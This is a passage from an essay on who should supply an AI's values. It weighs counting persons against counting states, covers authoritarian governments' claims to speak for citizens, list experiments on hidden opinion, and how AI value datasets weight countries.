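Afghanistan's position is similar. The Taliban have ruled since August 2021, but Russia is the only country that recognises them as the legitimate government, according to VOA's *Afghanistan marks 80 years at U.N. as Taliban are denied country’s seat*. In November 2026 Nasir Ahmad Faiq, an envoy of the former government, still held the country's UN seat. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Marks 80 Years of UN Membership* notes that the dispute is over his credentials, not the country's membership. In the terms used here, Afghanistan's weight is secure, but two parties claim its voice. The envoy has made little use of that voice at the General Assembly's annual debate. Khaama Press' *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth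 Consecutive Year* reports that he missed his scheduled speech in 2026 because he was attending another event.

An AI's builders could copy these rules, but the rules would be poor evidence of what people value. Effective control shows only whom people obey. Under the UN's habit of continuity, a country's representative may be someone appointed by a government that has since fallen. An Afghan who turns eighteen this year was about thirteen when the Afghan republic collapsed, and she has never voted for anyone who claims to represent her.

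### The governments' own case

China's government disputes that it rules without its people's consent. In a 2021 white paper, *China: Democracy That Works*, its State Council describes a "whole-process people's democracy" in which citizens directly elect local people's congresses, whose members elect the higher ones, and officials consult the public on laws and policies between elections. The State Council argues that people have little power if politicians court them before a vote and ignore them afterwards. It also says that a country's own people should judge its democracy, and that the test is whether it solves their problems.

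An authoritarian government's claim to speak for its people has some merit. An election gives very little information about what each voter wants, and a government that constantly consults its people could know them better than one that counts ballots every four years. The Chinese government could also point to the reduction of poverty as evidence that it has served people's interests. But the Communist Party controls who may stand for office and does not allow anyone to organise a campaign to replace it. If the people are to judge whether the government speaks for them, they need a safe way to say that it does not.

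A more troubling objection is that counting individuals amounts to regime change. If foreign engineers bypass a country's government and consult its citizens directly, they have passed judgement on its constitution without first asking anyone there. If the resulting AI then governs much of what happens in the world, the government may stay in office but lose most of its power. Given the history of colonial rule, many people might object even if they disliked their own leaders.

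Supporters of direct counting reply that it gives a government all the influence its people want it to have. If 90% of citizens share its values, those values get 90% of the country's weight. If citizens want experienced leaders to make the difficult decisions, that preference counts too. A government that truly speaks for its people would therefore lose little influence.

Defenders of an authoritarian government could answer that a people's will emerges from discussion under good leadership, and differs from a collection of private opinions gathered beforehand. This view is respectable, and it resembles the step in coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) where people grow up further together. But it doesn't explain why the discussion must exclude everyone who wants different leaders.

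The governments have a stronger argument when they ask who would decide which of them qualify to speak. V-Dem's best estimate is 92 autocracies, but Nord and colleagues say the number could be from 84 to 105, because 21 countries are too close to the line to classify with confidence. The biggest dispute is over India. The number of people with democratic rights fell from 3.9 billion to 2.2 billion between 2016 and 2025, according to Our World in Data, and India's 1.4 billion people account for most of the fall. Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates countries, calls India "partly free". In 2021, when V-Dem first called India an electoral autocracy, India's foreign minister complained about self-appointed custodians of the world.

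So if only democratic governments could speak for their people, a panel of experts' score for one country would determine who supplied the values for nearly 18% of humanity. Powerful governments would be no better judges. China and Russia already sit on the Credentials Committee, and V-Dem has just removed the United States from its list of liberal democracies. Counting persons directly in every country, Denmark as well as China, requires no list of qualifying governments. It also makes the charge of regime change harder to sustain, since no government would speak for its people.

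### Does counting persons escape the problem?

A ruler who can't speak for his citizens may still control what the AI learns about them. North Korea does not let independent pollsters in. China requires foreign organisations to conduct social surveys through licensed Chinese firms and with official approval. Written records would be unreliable too, because censors delete some of what people write and officials add to it. The political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2017 that China's government fabricates about 448 million social media posts a year. An AI that treated those posts as ordinary citizens' opinions would count the government employees who wrote them many times over.

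Fear also distorts survey answers. Suppose 70% of a population opposes the government and half of those people tell an interviewer that they support it. The survey will show 65% support, making the opposition look like a minority. But a flawed survey can still record some of the opposition, whereas the government itself would have claimed 100% support.

A detailed model of each mind, as CEV requires, would reveal views that people hide, but it would not by itself solve the problem of sincere views shaped by censorship. Philosophers and economists have studied a wider version of this problem as *adaptive preferences*.

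Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, named his book *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster asked why a just society should aim to satisfy people's wants if those wants have already shrunk to fit what is available. He objected to changes like the fox's, which happen without the person noticing. He did not object when people deliberately learn to be content with what they can have, which is self-control, or when they change their minds because they have tried both options.

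The economist Amartya Sen worried that people who have long been deprived learn to expect little, so they report more satisfaction than their circumstances justify. He cited a survey at Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Of the widowers, 48.5% said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5% of the widows, although widows were an especially deprived group. An AI that relied on what people said about their own health would have prioritized the widowers for medical care.

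Martha Nussbaum, an American philosopher, describes malnourished women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh who lacked a reliable supply of clean water. They had not complained, because they knew of no other way to live. After a government programme encouraged them to discuss their situation, they began to demand water, electricity and visits from a health worker. The extrapolation CEV proposes would probably have given the right answer in advance, since the women needed only to learn what was possible and talk about it.

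An experiment in Beijing suggests that censorship can have a similar effect. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) gave university students free tools for getting around China's internet controls. Access alone changed very little, because few students looked for politically sensitive news. When the researchers also encouraged some of them to read foreign news for a while, those students kept reading it afterwards, and their beliefs and attitudes changed in lasting ways. So an AI that only offered people more information might conclude that they didn't want it, but it could reach a very different conclusion if it worked out what they would think after reading it. The students attended an elite university, and other people might have changed less.

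Extrapolation is easiest to defend when it corrects a mistake of fact. Suppose a woman supports her government because she believes that foreigners pay all its opponents. If the belief is false, the AI should work out what she would think without it. But suppose she also values order more than freedom of speech, and still would after learning every relevant fact. Her schooling probably caused this preference, but Danish schools also help to explain why Danes value elections. A designer who discounts her preference because of her schooling, but doesn't discount theirs, is counting his own values as hers.

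Nussbaum accepts that some independent standard is necessary and offers a list of capabilities that every person should have, including political participation. An AI built on this list would take some of its values from it rather than from people's wishes. Designers who want to rely on wishes could at least apply the same corrections to everyone. They could ask whether each person would keep her view after hearing the best case against it and learning how she came to hold it, though someone would still have to decide what counts as the best case. They could also let people in every country examine the method.

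The Chinese Communist Party claims to represent people's fundamental interests, which may differ from what people say they want today. The designers of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would be claiming similar knowledge. They would need to show that their method could return answers they disliked, including that a billion people, if fully informed, would prefer one-party rule.

### Remedies for a captured voice

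The crudest remedy is to exclude autocracies. By V-Dem's figures, this would leave 26% of humanity to choose the values of an AI that affected everyone. It would also punish people for having bad rulers, as Rawls's treatment of outlaw states does. Excluding only closed autocracies would still remove 2.3 billion people. A coalition of democracies, which Forethought has considered, might be a practical way to start a project, but its members would need another way to include the remaining 74%. When the UN General Assembly turned away South Africa's government in 1974, it also invited two South African liberation movements to attend as observers, which gave a voice to some of the people that government had silenced.

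Discounting is less drastic. Designers could multiply each country's weight by a score for how democratic it is, such as V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1. According to Nord and colleagues, the average for the world's people has fallen by 30% from a peak of 0.39, which makes it about 0.27. Nearly three-quarters of humanity's weight would disappear, and a person in a country with a score of 0.8 would count eight times as much as one in a country with a score of 0.1. Discounting makes sense for a delegate's vote, as in Barberà and Jackson's formula, but not for the people themselves, who have as much at stake as anybody else. The history of the Fourteenth Amendment suggests that powerful members of a union might not enforce such a penalty against one another.

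Counting the people rather than their government avoids this confusion. The ruler would count as one person, and the designers would use his government's statements only as evidence of what citizens want. Of the four remedies, this one fits one-person-one-weight best and is morally the strongest. It is also the one a ruler has most reason to resist. If he keeps researchers out, the designers will have to rely on emigrants, leaked records and comparisons with similar countries. Emigrants often differ from the people who stayed, and some left because they hated the government.

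The designers could instead hold a country's share in trust until its people can speak freely. The UN does something similar by leaving Myanmar's seat with the ousted government's ambassador. But a trustee who uses the share becomes another unelected representative, and choosing one is difficult: *Who is a legitimate government in exile* repeats the view that clear criteria for such governments are almost impossible to set out. A trustee who leaves the share unused gives everyone else more influence in the meantime. With 74% of the world's weight in trust, the other 26% would decide everything until the trusts ended. If the AI's values were fixed by then, the people who had waited would receive a share they could no longer use.

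A trust therefore works better for things that can wait. Builders could set aside land, computing power or money for a country and postpone irreversible decisions. They could act right away on wishes that almost everyone shares, such as not starving.

A further difficulty is that a ruler would gain nothing by meeting the conditions for ending a trust, because his people's share of the AI would go to them and not to him. Myanmar's government at least has something to gain by meeting the conditions set by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). ASEAN held its November 2026 summit without Myanmar but offered to restore its full political representation gradually if it made progress on a peace plan. Even so, *Myanmar's army-backed leader says he is reconsidering ASEAN ties* (2026) reports that Min Aung Hlaing, who led the coup and became president in April, complained that ASEAN had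 never put such pressure on another member.

Holding a separate share for each person would reduce an authoritarian ruler's power to delay people's claims. An emigrant could claim her share as soon as she was safe, without waiting for her country to change or for anyone to recognise a government in exile. Those who stayed would still depend on the ruler, and some would die before they could speak for themselves.

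## What surveys show about citizens, governments and the preferred unit

Designers who wanted to count citizens directly would probably begin with surveys, since nobody can yet model a person's mind in the detail that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) requires. Social scientists have compared values across countries for about half a century, and their results give a fair idea of how much a single national position would leave out. The surveys are less reliable on what people under authoritarian rule think of their rulers, and nobody designed them to determine how an AI should count people.

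### How much fellow citizens disagree

Researchers measure how much of the world's disagreement lies between countries by splitting the *variance*, the average squared distance of people's answers from the overall mean, into a part between countries and a part within them. Suppose two countries of equal size average 4 and 6 on a question. Each average is one point from the overall mean of 5, so the variance between countries is 1. Within each country, people's answers typically lie two points from the national average, so the variance within countries is 4. Differences between countries then make up 20% of the total variance of 5. If the answers in each country follow a bell curve, a random person from the lower-scoring country will outscore a random person from the other about a quarter of the time.

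Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016), in *Does Country Equate with Culture?*, pooled 558 studies covering 32 countries and regions. The studies measured four values popularized by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede: acceptance of unequal power, individualism, preference for competition over care, and unease about uncertainty. Only 16% to 21% of the variance in these values lay between countries, and the rest lay within them.

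The average respondent in these studies was 28.9 years old and had 14.1 years of education, so the studies provide little evidence about older or less educated people. Taras and colleagues also had only the average for each sample, so they compared groups within a country, such as Brazilian students and Brazilian managers, rather than individuals. In studies that use each person's answers, country usually explains even less of the variance. Hofstede attributed 4.2% of the variance in his survey answers to country, and a later reanalysis of his data put it between 1% and 7%, depending on the question. But a person's answers can also change with her mood, which adds to the variance within a country even when people don't disagree, so the lowest figures probably exaggerate how much fellow citizens differ.

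Taras and colleagues also grouped people in other ways. Seven broad occupations accounted for about half the variance in acceptance of unequal power, far more than 32 countries did. Country accounted for more of the variance on competition and care, with 18.5% against 12.8% for occupation, although having more groups gave it an advantage. An assembly that gave each of the seven occupations equal weight would therefore group people with similar attitudes to hierarchy better than the United Nations does, although nobody proposes one.

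In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) also found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. They used three datasets: students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people), representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359) and representative samples from 62 countries (84,887). People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values related to autonomy, relationships and competence. On average, country explained a little over a tenth of the variance. The main exception was values related to conformity, on which people agreed more within countries and differed more between them.

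However, agreement about general values can hide disagreement about rules. Two people may both value freedom but disagree about whether it includes the freedom to insult a prophet. In 2019 the Pew Research Center found that 94% of Swedes but only 7% of Nigerians thought society should accept homosexuality. If the world consisted of only these two countries, with equal populations, the difference between them would account for about 76% of the variance in answers to that question. Sweden and Nigeria are extreme cases, but an AI's designers would have to deal with questions like this one, and an average over general values would not prepare them for it.

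Cindel White, Michael Muthukrishna and Ara Norenzayan (2021) analysed World Values Survey answers from 243,118 people in 88 countries. People who shared a religion resembled each other more than people of different religions did, even across borders, and so did people without a religion. But country predicted people's values better than religion did. Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev (2024) used the same survey to follow 76 countries from 1981 to 2022. They found that national values had moved further apart, especially on tolerance and self-expression, though neighbouring countries had become more alike.

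A national unit is therefore a poor but not arbitrary summary of the people in it. General values are spread fairly evenly across countries, so how each country's views are reported matters much more than how much weight the country gets, as with scattered minorities. For questions like Pew's on homosexuality, the weights also matter a great deal.

### Asking people what they dare not say

A survey can record disagreements within a country only if people reveal them. When a truthful answer might be dangerous, researchers sometimes use a *list experiment*, in which people report how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones.

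To estimate how many people support a president, pollsters can randomly divide 1,000 people into two groups of 500. People in the first group see three harmless statements, such as "I follow football", and say how many are true of them, but not which ones. The second group sees the same three statements plus "I support the president". If the first group's average is 1.6 and the second's is 2.3, the extra statement must have added 0.7, so about 70% of people support the president. If 85% say they do when pollsters ask them directly, roughly 15% of the population seems to be answering falsely.

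The protection fails when a person in the second group answers "none", because this reveals that she does not support the president. Researchers therefore try to include at least one statement that nearly everyone can count. The method is also less precise than a direct question put to all 1,000 people. With ordinary variation in the counts, the estimate of 70% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 3 for the direct question.

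A list experiment estimates how many people in a group hold a view without identifying them. That is enough for a country's report to show the right proportions, but not for an AI using something like Bostrom's parliamentary model, where each person's delegate would need to know what else that person wants and what they would give up for it.

**Russia.** Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter (2017) used the method in early 2015, about a year after Russia annexed Crimea, when direct polls showed very high approval of Vladimir Putin. Their lists named other politicians, and people said how many they supported. The results implied that about 80% of Russians supported Putin, within ten points of the direct answers. Frye and colleagues concluded that his popularity was largely real, which suggests that people under an authoritarian government don't necessarily oppose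 it in secret.

The same four researchers repeated the exercise in later years and published a cautionary note in 2023. The newer lists showed considerably less support for Putin than direct questions did. That could mean more Russians had become afraid to answer honestly, but the researchers did not think their lists could establish this, because of a problem called *artificial deflation*.

People may count fewer items on a longer list because they lose track, hurry, or judge the other names more harshly once Putin's is among them. In the example above, if one person in ten in the second group left out an item for one of these reasons, the average would fall from 2.3 to 2.2, and support for the president would appear to be 60%. It could then look as if people had overstated their support out of fear when asked directly, even if they had answered honestly.

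Researchers can test for this with a placebo, an added item that nobody has reason to lie about. Suppose 50% of people say they like tea when asked directly, but a list experiment puts the figure at 40%. Fear cannot explain that ten-point gap. If a list about the president in the same survey shows a 15-point gap, perhaps only five points reflect fear. Frye and colleagues had already found signs of a small effect like this in 2015, so Putin's true support then may have been slightly higher than their estimate.

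Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg (2019) ran an online survey in China with four list experiments, each based on a question researchers often use to measure support for a government. In all four, fewer people expressed support through the lists than when asked directly. The gaps ranged from 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points and were greatest among wealthy, urban, female and younger respondents.

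Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick (2024) found something similar. Direct surveys routinely show more than 90% of Chinese citizens supporting the government, but using lists, they estimated support for the Communist Party at between 50% and 70%. They also estimated that fear of repression keeps about 40% of citizens from joining protests against the government. They recommend that scholars stop using direct questions to measure political opinion in China.

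Carter and colleagues treat their figures as an upper bound, since some people may be too frightened to answer honestly even through a list. But artificial deflation would make the true figure higher than the estimate. Nobody knows which error is larger, so calling the figures an upper bound is too strong. Still, it would take a lot of careless counting to produce a gap of 25 points, and the smaller gap in Russia in 2015 suggests that lists do not always produce a gap that large. Many Chinese citizens probably hide their opposition, though the number is uncertain.

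The size of the error for an AI's designers would depend on the question. If 90% of Chinese people claimed to support some arrangement and only 60% really did, a direct survey would overstate global support by about five percentage points, because China has 17% of the world's people. A government that claimed unanimous support would overstate it by nearly seven. Few questions are as dangerous to answer as whether one supports the ruling party. People may speak freely about how to care for elderly parents or whether animals matter, so an ordinary survey on such subjects may work reasonably well in China, as long as the authorities allow it.

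Even perfectly private answers would not solve the problem of adaptive preferences. But the list experiments suggest that researchers can learn something about people under an authoritarian government without taking that government's word. They also suggest that some such governments would keep substantial support when people answer privately. On Carter and colleagues' figures, at least half of China's population would still support the Chinese Communist Party.

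### Which unit would people choose?

Farsan Ghassim, Mathias Koenig-Archibugi and Luis Cabrera come closest to testing the choice between persons and states in *Public opinion on institutional designs for the United Nations* (2022). They surveyed people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, and asked each to choose between imaginary versions of the UN that differed in several ways at once. According to Good Authority's *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, these included how to divide votes between countries, how to appoint delegates, whether some members should have a veto, and whether democracies should have special rights. The versions also differed in how binding decisions were and what share of votes a decision needed.

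Researchers call this a *conjoint experiment*. Because a computer combines the features at random, a feature's popularity cannot be explained by the other features it appears with. If versions with one voting rule win 54% of their comparisons and versions with another win 46%, the difference must come from the rule or from chance. The method also makes it harder for people to give the answer that sounds best, since every choice involves several features at once.

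Ghassim and colleagues found widespread support for maintaining or increasing the UN's authority over its members. They also found support for giving control to bodies that would represent each country's citizens more directly. Many people would apparently like someone other than their government's ambassador to speak for them, but this doesn't mean they want every person to have equal weight. A directly elected Spanish delegate could hold one vote among 193 or a vote scaled to Spain's population.

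National interest seems to affect how people want votes to be weighted, since their preferences varied with whether a reform would give their own country more or less influence. The table shows what each of the six countries would gain if votes were weighted by population instead of being equal for every state.

| Country | Share if states count equally | Share of world population | How many times larger |
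|---|---|---|---|
| India | 0.52% | 17.8% | 34 |
| China | 0.52% | 17.0% | 33 |
| United States | 0.52% | 4.2% | 8 |
| Russia | 0.52% | about 1.7% | 3 |
| Spain | 0.52% | about 0.58% | 1.1 |
| Argentina | 0.52% | about 0.55% | 1.1 |

All six countries have more than 43 million people, so none of them would lose voting weight if persons were counted instead of states. The survey by Ghassim and colleagues therefore doesn't measure opinion in countries like Estonia or Tuvalu, whose people would lose most of their weight. If people follow national interest, support for counting persons in these six countries would overstate support among governments elsewhere. In the Security Council, China, Russia and the United States also have vetoes, which give them much more power than a share of votes would. Americans might prefer 4.2% of the votes to 0.52% and still dislike both if either meant giving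 up the veto.

The Chinese and Russian answers also call for some caution. People in those countries may repeat their government's position on the UN, although the subject is less dangerous than the popularity of their rulers. Supporting an imaginary reform also requires no sacrifice. LSE's *New survey finds public support for increasing UN authority over member states* quotes Koenig-Archibugi as saying that the survey disproves the common portrayal of publics as hostile to international institutions. The survey does weaken that portrayal, but people who favor an institution in a survey may change their minds when other members outvote their country on something they care about.

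Ghassim and Pauli, in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed more than 42,000 people in 17 countries. Some respondents were asked about a world government without further details, and others about specific versions of one. An international majority rejected the idea only when the question gave no details and the researchers weighted each country equally. When larger countries got more weight, the same answers did not produce a majority against it. Anyone who wants to say whether "the world" wants a world government must therefore first choose whether to count persons or states equally. An AI's designers would have to make the same choice to interpret a world survey about which unit to use.

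Ghassim, in *New Oxford/Dublin research*, describes the survey as evidence of a largely overlooked majority in favor of stronger and more democratic global governance. Much of that support seems to depend on the details. People were more willing to accept a world government if it was democratic and dealt only with global problems. A cautious designer would describe an AI that left minor personal choices to individuals in similar terms.

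### Equal shares at a known cost

Adrien Fabre, Thomas Douenne and Linus Mattauch studied support for a form of equal inclusion that would cost money. They used surveys of 40,680 people in 20 countries, including the United States, China and India but not Russia. The surveys asked about climate policies, including a world assembly to draft climate treaties, elected by all adults on Earth with one vote each. They also asked how countries should divide the right to emit greenhouse gases. Fabre and colleagues report majority support for global climate policies in all 20 countries, and a preference for dividing emission rights equally per person.

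They then surveyed 8,000 people in the United States, France, Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom about a more concrete plan to cap the world's emissions, sell permits, and use the money to pay every adult in the world the same income, about $30 a month. The survey told Americans that a typical American would lose about $85 a month. About three-quarters of the Europeans and just over half of the Americans supported the plan anyway.

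This support is better evidence than support for a UN reform that would cost respondents nothing, because they knew they would probably pay. Fabre and colleagues also ran a list experiment and found no sign that people had exaggerated their support to seem generous. But nobody actually had to pay $85, and a campaign against it might have changed many minds. Only a narrow majority of Americans supported the plan, and a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of senators.

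The plan shares out money, which is different from sharing influence over an AI's values. A person might willingly send $85 a month to strangers without wanting their religious views to count as much as hers in deciding what a powerful machine will allow. None of these surveys covered this question, and public opinion on it remains largely unknown. The surveys do suggest that a government that refused equal shares of an AI's benefits could not safely claim that its people had forced it to.

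### How 31% becomes 64%

The choice of unit also affects warnings about what the world's people would do with power. Forethought argues that a global democracy might increase the risk of authoritarianism. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which, it says, 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. But Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which appears to report on the same survey, puts the figure at 31%.

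Pew interviewed 30,861 adults in 24 countries between February and May 2023. It calculated the share of adults in each country who approved of rule by a leader who can ignore parliament and the courts, rule by the army, or both. The shares ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India. Pew then took the median, the point with half the countries on each side. This gives India the same weight as Sweden, which has less than a hundredth of India's population.

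Forethought's figure almost certainly weights each country by its population. The 24 countries have about 3.5 billion people, of whom roughly 42% live in India and 8% in Indonesia, where 77% of people approved of at least one of the systems. Those two countries contribute

(0.42 × 85%) + (0.08 × 77%) ≈ 42%

For the total to reach 64%, support in the other 22 countries would have to average about 44%, weighted by population. That is plausible, because several of the larger ones, such as Mexico, also showed high support. Without India, the total would fall to about 49%.

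Pew Research Center's *Attitudes toward different types of government systems* reports the two questions separately, which produces still other headlines.

| What the figure counts | Unit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People who approve of a strong leader or military rule | Persons (probably) | 64% |
| Approval of either system in the median country | Countries | 31% |
| Approval of a strong leader in the median country | Countries | 26% |
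| Approval of military rule in the median country | Countries | 15% |
| Countries where a majority rejects a strong leader | Countries, by majority view | 19 of 24 |

The 64% figure is the better guide to what most people in these countries think, and it is worrying. A reader who saw only Pew's median would badly underestimate how many people are open to authoritarian rule. But if each country cast one vote according to its majority's view, the same interviews would produce a wide margin against a strong leader.

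Approving of a strong leader is also different from wanting to abolish democracy. People could call as many systems good as they liked, and a majority in every country approved of elected representatives. In India, the share who approved of elected representatives and the share who approved of at least one authoritarian system add up to more than 100%, so at least 35% of people must have approved of both. When Pew asked people to say in their own words how to improve their democracy, hardly anyone proposed replacing it with something undemocratic. The share was highest in Greece, Israel and Spain, at 1%. The survey asked people about governing their own country, and those who want a strong leader at home may be especially opposed to a foreign one.

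Some people in rich democracies also support authoritarian rule. In the United Kingdom, 47% of people with below-median incomes approved of at least one of the two systems, compared with 27% of richer people. In the United States, 38% of adults under 30 did, compared with 26% of those aged 65 or over. Excluding whole countries would shut out the Indians who rejected both systems while still including these British and American supporters.

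Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies partly because only 31% of people in the countries most likely to join an international AI project approved of authoritarian rule. (Pew's median is also 31%, but it is a different figure.) That comparison depends heavily on India. If India's 1.48 billion people joined a coalition of a billion people with 31% approval, and the coalition weighted its members by population, approval would rise to about 63%. If each member had one vote, adding India would hardly change the figure.

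## How AI developers already count people and countries

AI developers already make a small version of this choice when they ask the public how a chatbot should behave. If they question 1,000 people in each of several countries and pool the answers, they give each country equal weight, even if they didn't intend to. If they accept anyone who visits a website, they give more weight to countries with more interested visitors. Every dataset of human values that covers more than one country weights those countries in some way.

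These datasets help to steer assistants, which companies replace every few months, so the stakes are much lower than they would be for a superintelligence. Nobody collected the datasets to set a permanent value target for the world. They are evidence of what researchers find practical, which may differ from what a developer would choose if the choice were final.

### The World Values Survey's two weights

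AI researchers often use the World Values Survey to find out what people in different countries believe. The survey interviews between about 1,000 and a few thousand people in most countries, whatever the country's size. Its data files include optional weights that an analyst can multiply each person's answers by, and the International Household Survey Network lists these weights by country.

The population weight sets how many compatriots each respondent represents. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2023) lists it as 18,730 for each of Chile's 1,000 respondents. IHSN lists about 43,908 for each of Argentina's 1,003, and IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) lists about 34,095 for each of Türkiye's 2,415. Another weight scales every national sample to 1,000, so IHSN lists a weight of 0.654 for each of Germany's 1,528 respondents. The table shows how much three countries would each contribute to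 a pooled average.

| Country | No weight | Equal-sized samples | Population weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile | 22.6% | 33.3% | 12.9% |
| Argentina | 22.7% | 33.3% | 30.3% |
| Türkiye | 54.7% | 33.3% | 56.7% |

If an analyst applies no weights, each country counts in proportion to its number of interviews. Türkiye's share then happens to be close to its share of the three countries' combined population, but Chile counts as much as Argentina, which has more than twice as many people.

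Survey organisations have different defaults for weighting countries. The European Social Survey (2023) recommends a weight that accounts for population, whereas analysts of the AmericasBarometer (2025) typically give each country's survey equal weight. CESSDA's *Weights of survey data*, a guide from a consortium of European data archives, recommends population weights for combining countries but not for comparing them. By that advice, a developer would need population weights to estimate what humanity thinks, but not to compare Chileans with Argentines.

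The choice affects an average only if people in large countries answer differently from people in small ones. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, report answers to a question about whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. A strong economy was the choice of 41.2% of people in the United States, 83.1% in Russia and 48.7% in Türkiye. With equal weights, the average is

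(41.2 + 83.1 + 48.7) / 3 ≈ 58%

With present populations of about 349, 143 and 88 million, it is

(349 × 41.2 + 143 × 83.1 + 88 × 48.7) / 580 ≈ 53%

If each country reported only its majority's view, one country in three would support a strong economy. The two averages differ by only five points here, far less than the gap between 31% and 64% in the figures on authoritarian rule, where India accounted for most of the gap.

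Population weights also magnify the effect of any error in a large country's sample. IHSN notes that the survey's samples from China, India and Nigeria included too few rural and illiterate people. If this made India's result wrong by ten points, a population-weighted world average would be off by about 1.8 points, but an average of 60 equally weighted countries would be off by less than 0.2. The survey has a separate weight to correct such imbalances within a country, but it can't recover the views of a group that interviewers never reached.

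### Visitors, countries and regions

The Moral Machine was a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should save in an unavoidable crash. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Edmond Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They pooled the decisions for their worldwide results, so a country's weight depended on how many of its people visited and how many dilemmas they answered. Many visitors were young, male and college-educated. To compare cultures, Awad and colleagues averaged the answers within each of 130 countries and sorted the countries into three clusters, so a country with 100 respondents counted as much as one with many thousands.

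Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues used the same website's data to build a voting system for such dilemmas. They estimated the preferences of each of 1.3 million people and averaged the results. This gave each person equal weight, but included only people who had found the website.

Durmus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic used countries as their units. They collected 2,556 questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's international surveys into a dataset called GlobalOpinionQA. For each question, they calculated the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer, then measured how closely a language model's probabilities for the answers matched those shares. The match was closest for the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

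This method compares the model with one country at a time, so it needs no global average and no rule for weighting India against Iceland. It preserves the share of people in each country who gave each answer to a question, but not how one person's answers to different questions are connected. Durmus and colleagues acknowledge that national averages hide a great deal of variation.

The researchers also asked the model to answer as someone from a particular country would. Answering as a Russian, it gave a 73.9% probability to the answer that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. Only about 31% of Russians had chosen that answer, and 42.1% had called it acceptable. A developer who relied on such a model to represent Russia's values would have used a stereotyped answer that most Russians had not chosen.

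In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) combined several units of inclusion. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking online workers, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models and rate the replies. The United Kingdom and the United States each supplied a sample of 300, matched to the census by age, sex and ethnicity. The researchers also ran 33 other national studies, with quotas meant to represent each region of the world about equally. The United Kingdom has less than 1% of the world's people but made up a fifth of the planned sample. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the two large samples tilt the dataset towards Western countries.

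To test how much the choice of people matters, they also repeatedly drew small groups from the American sample, let each group choose its favourite model, and measured how well that model suited everyone else. Groups of ten chose badly more often than groups of 100, and groups of men tended to choose models that suited other people less well. Groups of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the whole population than representative groups of the same size, so a developer who looked only at the average would have preferred them, even though their choices seemed to work less well for people who were not white.

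The regional quotas could also change which model ranks first. One model ranked seven places higher among participants from Africa than in the full sample, and another ranked seven places lower among those from Asia. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses the dataset to tune models to individual users. For an assistant, personalization avoids much of the problem, because two people who want different replies can both get them. A value target for the whole world cannot be personalized this way when people disagree about something they share.

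### Opinion groups that count like states

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let a sample of 1,002 American adults write principles for a chatbot. The participants proposed statements, such as one that the AI should never sexually harass users, and cast 38,252 votes on these and on 21 examples from the researchers (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*). The researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, then used the most widely accepted ones to train a model.

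Each participant had an equal opportunity to vote, but the researchers did not simply choose the statements with the most votes. They used software to sort participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of each group that agreed with it:

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Suppose group A has 700 members and group B has 300. If 98% of A and 70% of B agree with a statement, it has the support of about 90% of all participants and a score of 0.69. If 86% of each group agree with a second statement, it has less support overall but a higher score, 0.74. Only the second statement would have passed the researchers' cut-off of 0.723, which gave the public's list as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own.

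The formula gives groups equal influence regardless of size, as one-state-one-weight does for countries. It protects minorities better than counting votes does, but only if they are distinctive enough for the software to group them separately.

If a developer used 193 countries as the formula's groups, a statement that 99% of people in every country accepted would score only 0.99¹⁹³, or about 0.14. Taking the 193rd root would correct for the number of countries, but any government that supplied its country's answers could still veto a statement by reporting that none of its people agreed, which would reduce the score to zero.

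Huang and colleagues describe their sample as small and not globally representative, and they excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) also tested their method only on Americans. Their 500 participants judged which of two values was wiser in a given situation, such as advising someone about an abortion, and 89% thought the resulting ranking was fair. People from one country may accept a result they voted against more easily than people from 193 countries would.

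### Samples since 2025

More recent projects include more countries, but their samples are still limited. Each of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues includes about 1,000 people from dozens of countries. A sample of 1,000 proportional to world population would have one person for every 8.3 million, including 178 from India and 42 from the United States. Nearly half of United Nations member states have fewer than 8.3 million people. Dividing the sample equally among member states would give each about five people, too few to learn much about any one country.

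Meta's Community Alignment dataset covers the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 66% of its comparisons between replies are in Italian, French, Portuguese or Hindi rather than English. India would count for 20% of the total if a developer weighted the five countries equally and about 68% if the developer weighted them by population, so the same data could train noticeably different models.

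The Meta project also dealt with a problem that no weighting can solve, which is that the replies people choose from can limit the result. Ordinary language models give similar replies when a developer asks for several, so people who want something different can't choose it. The researchers deliberately generated more varied replies and found that models could then learn people's different preferences more easily.

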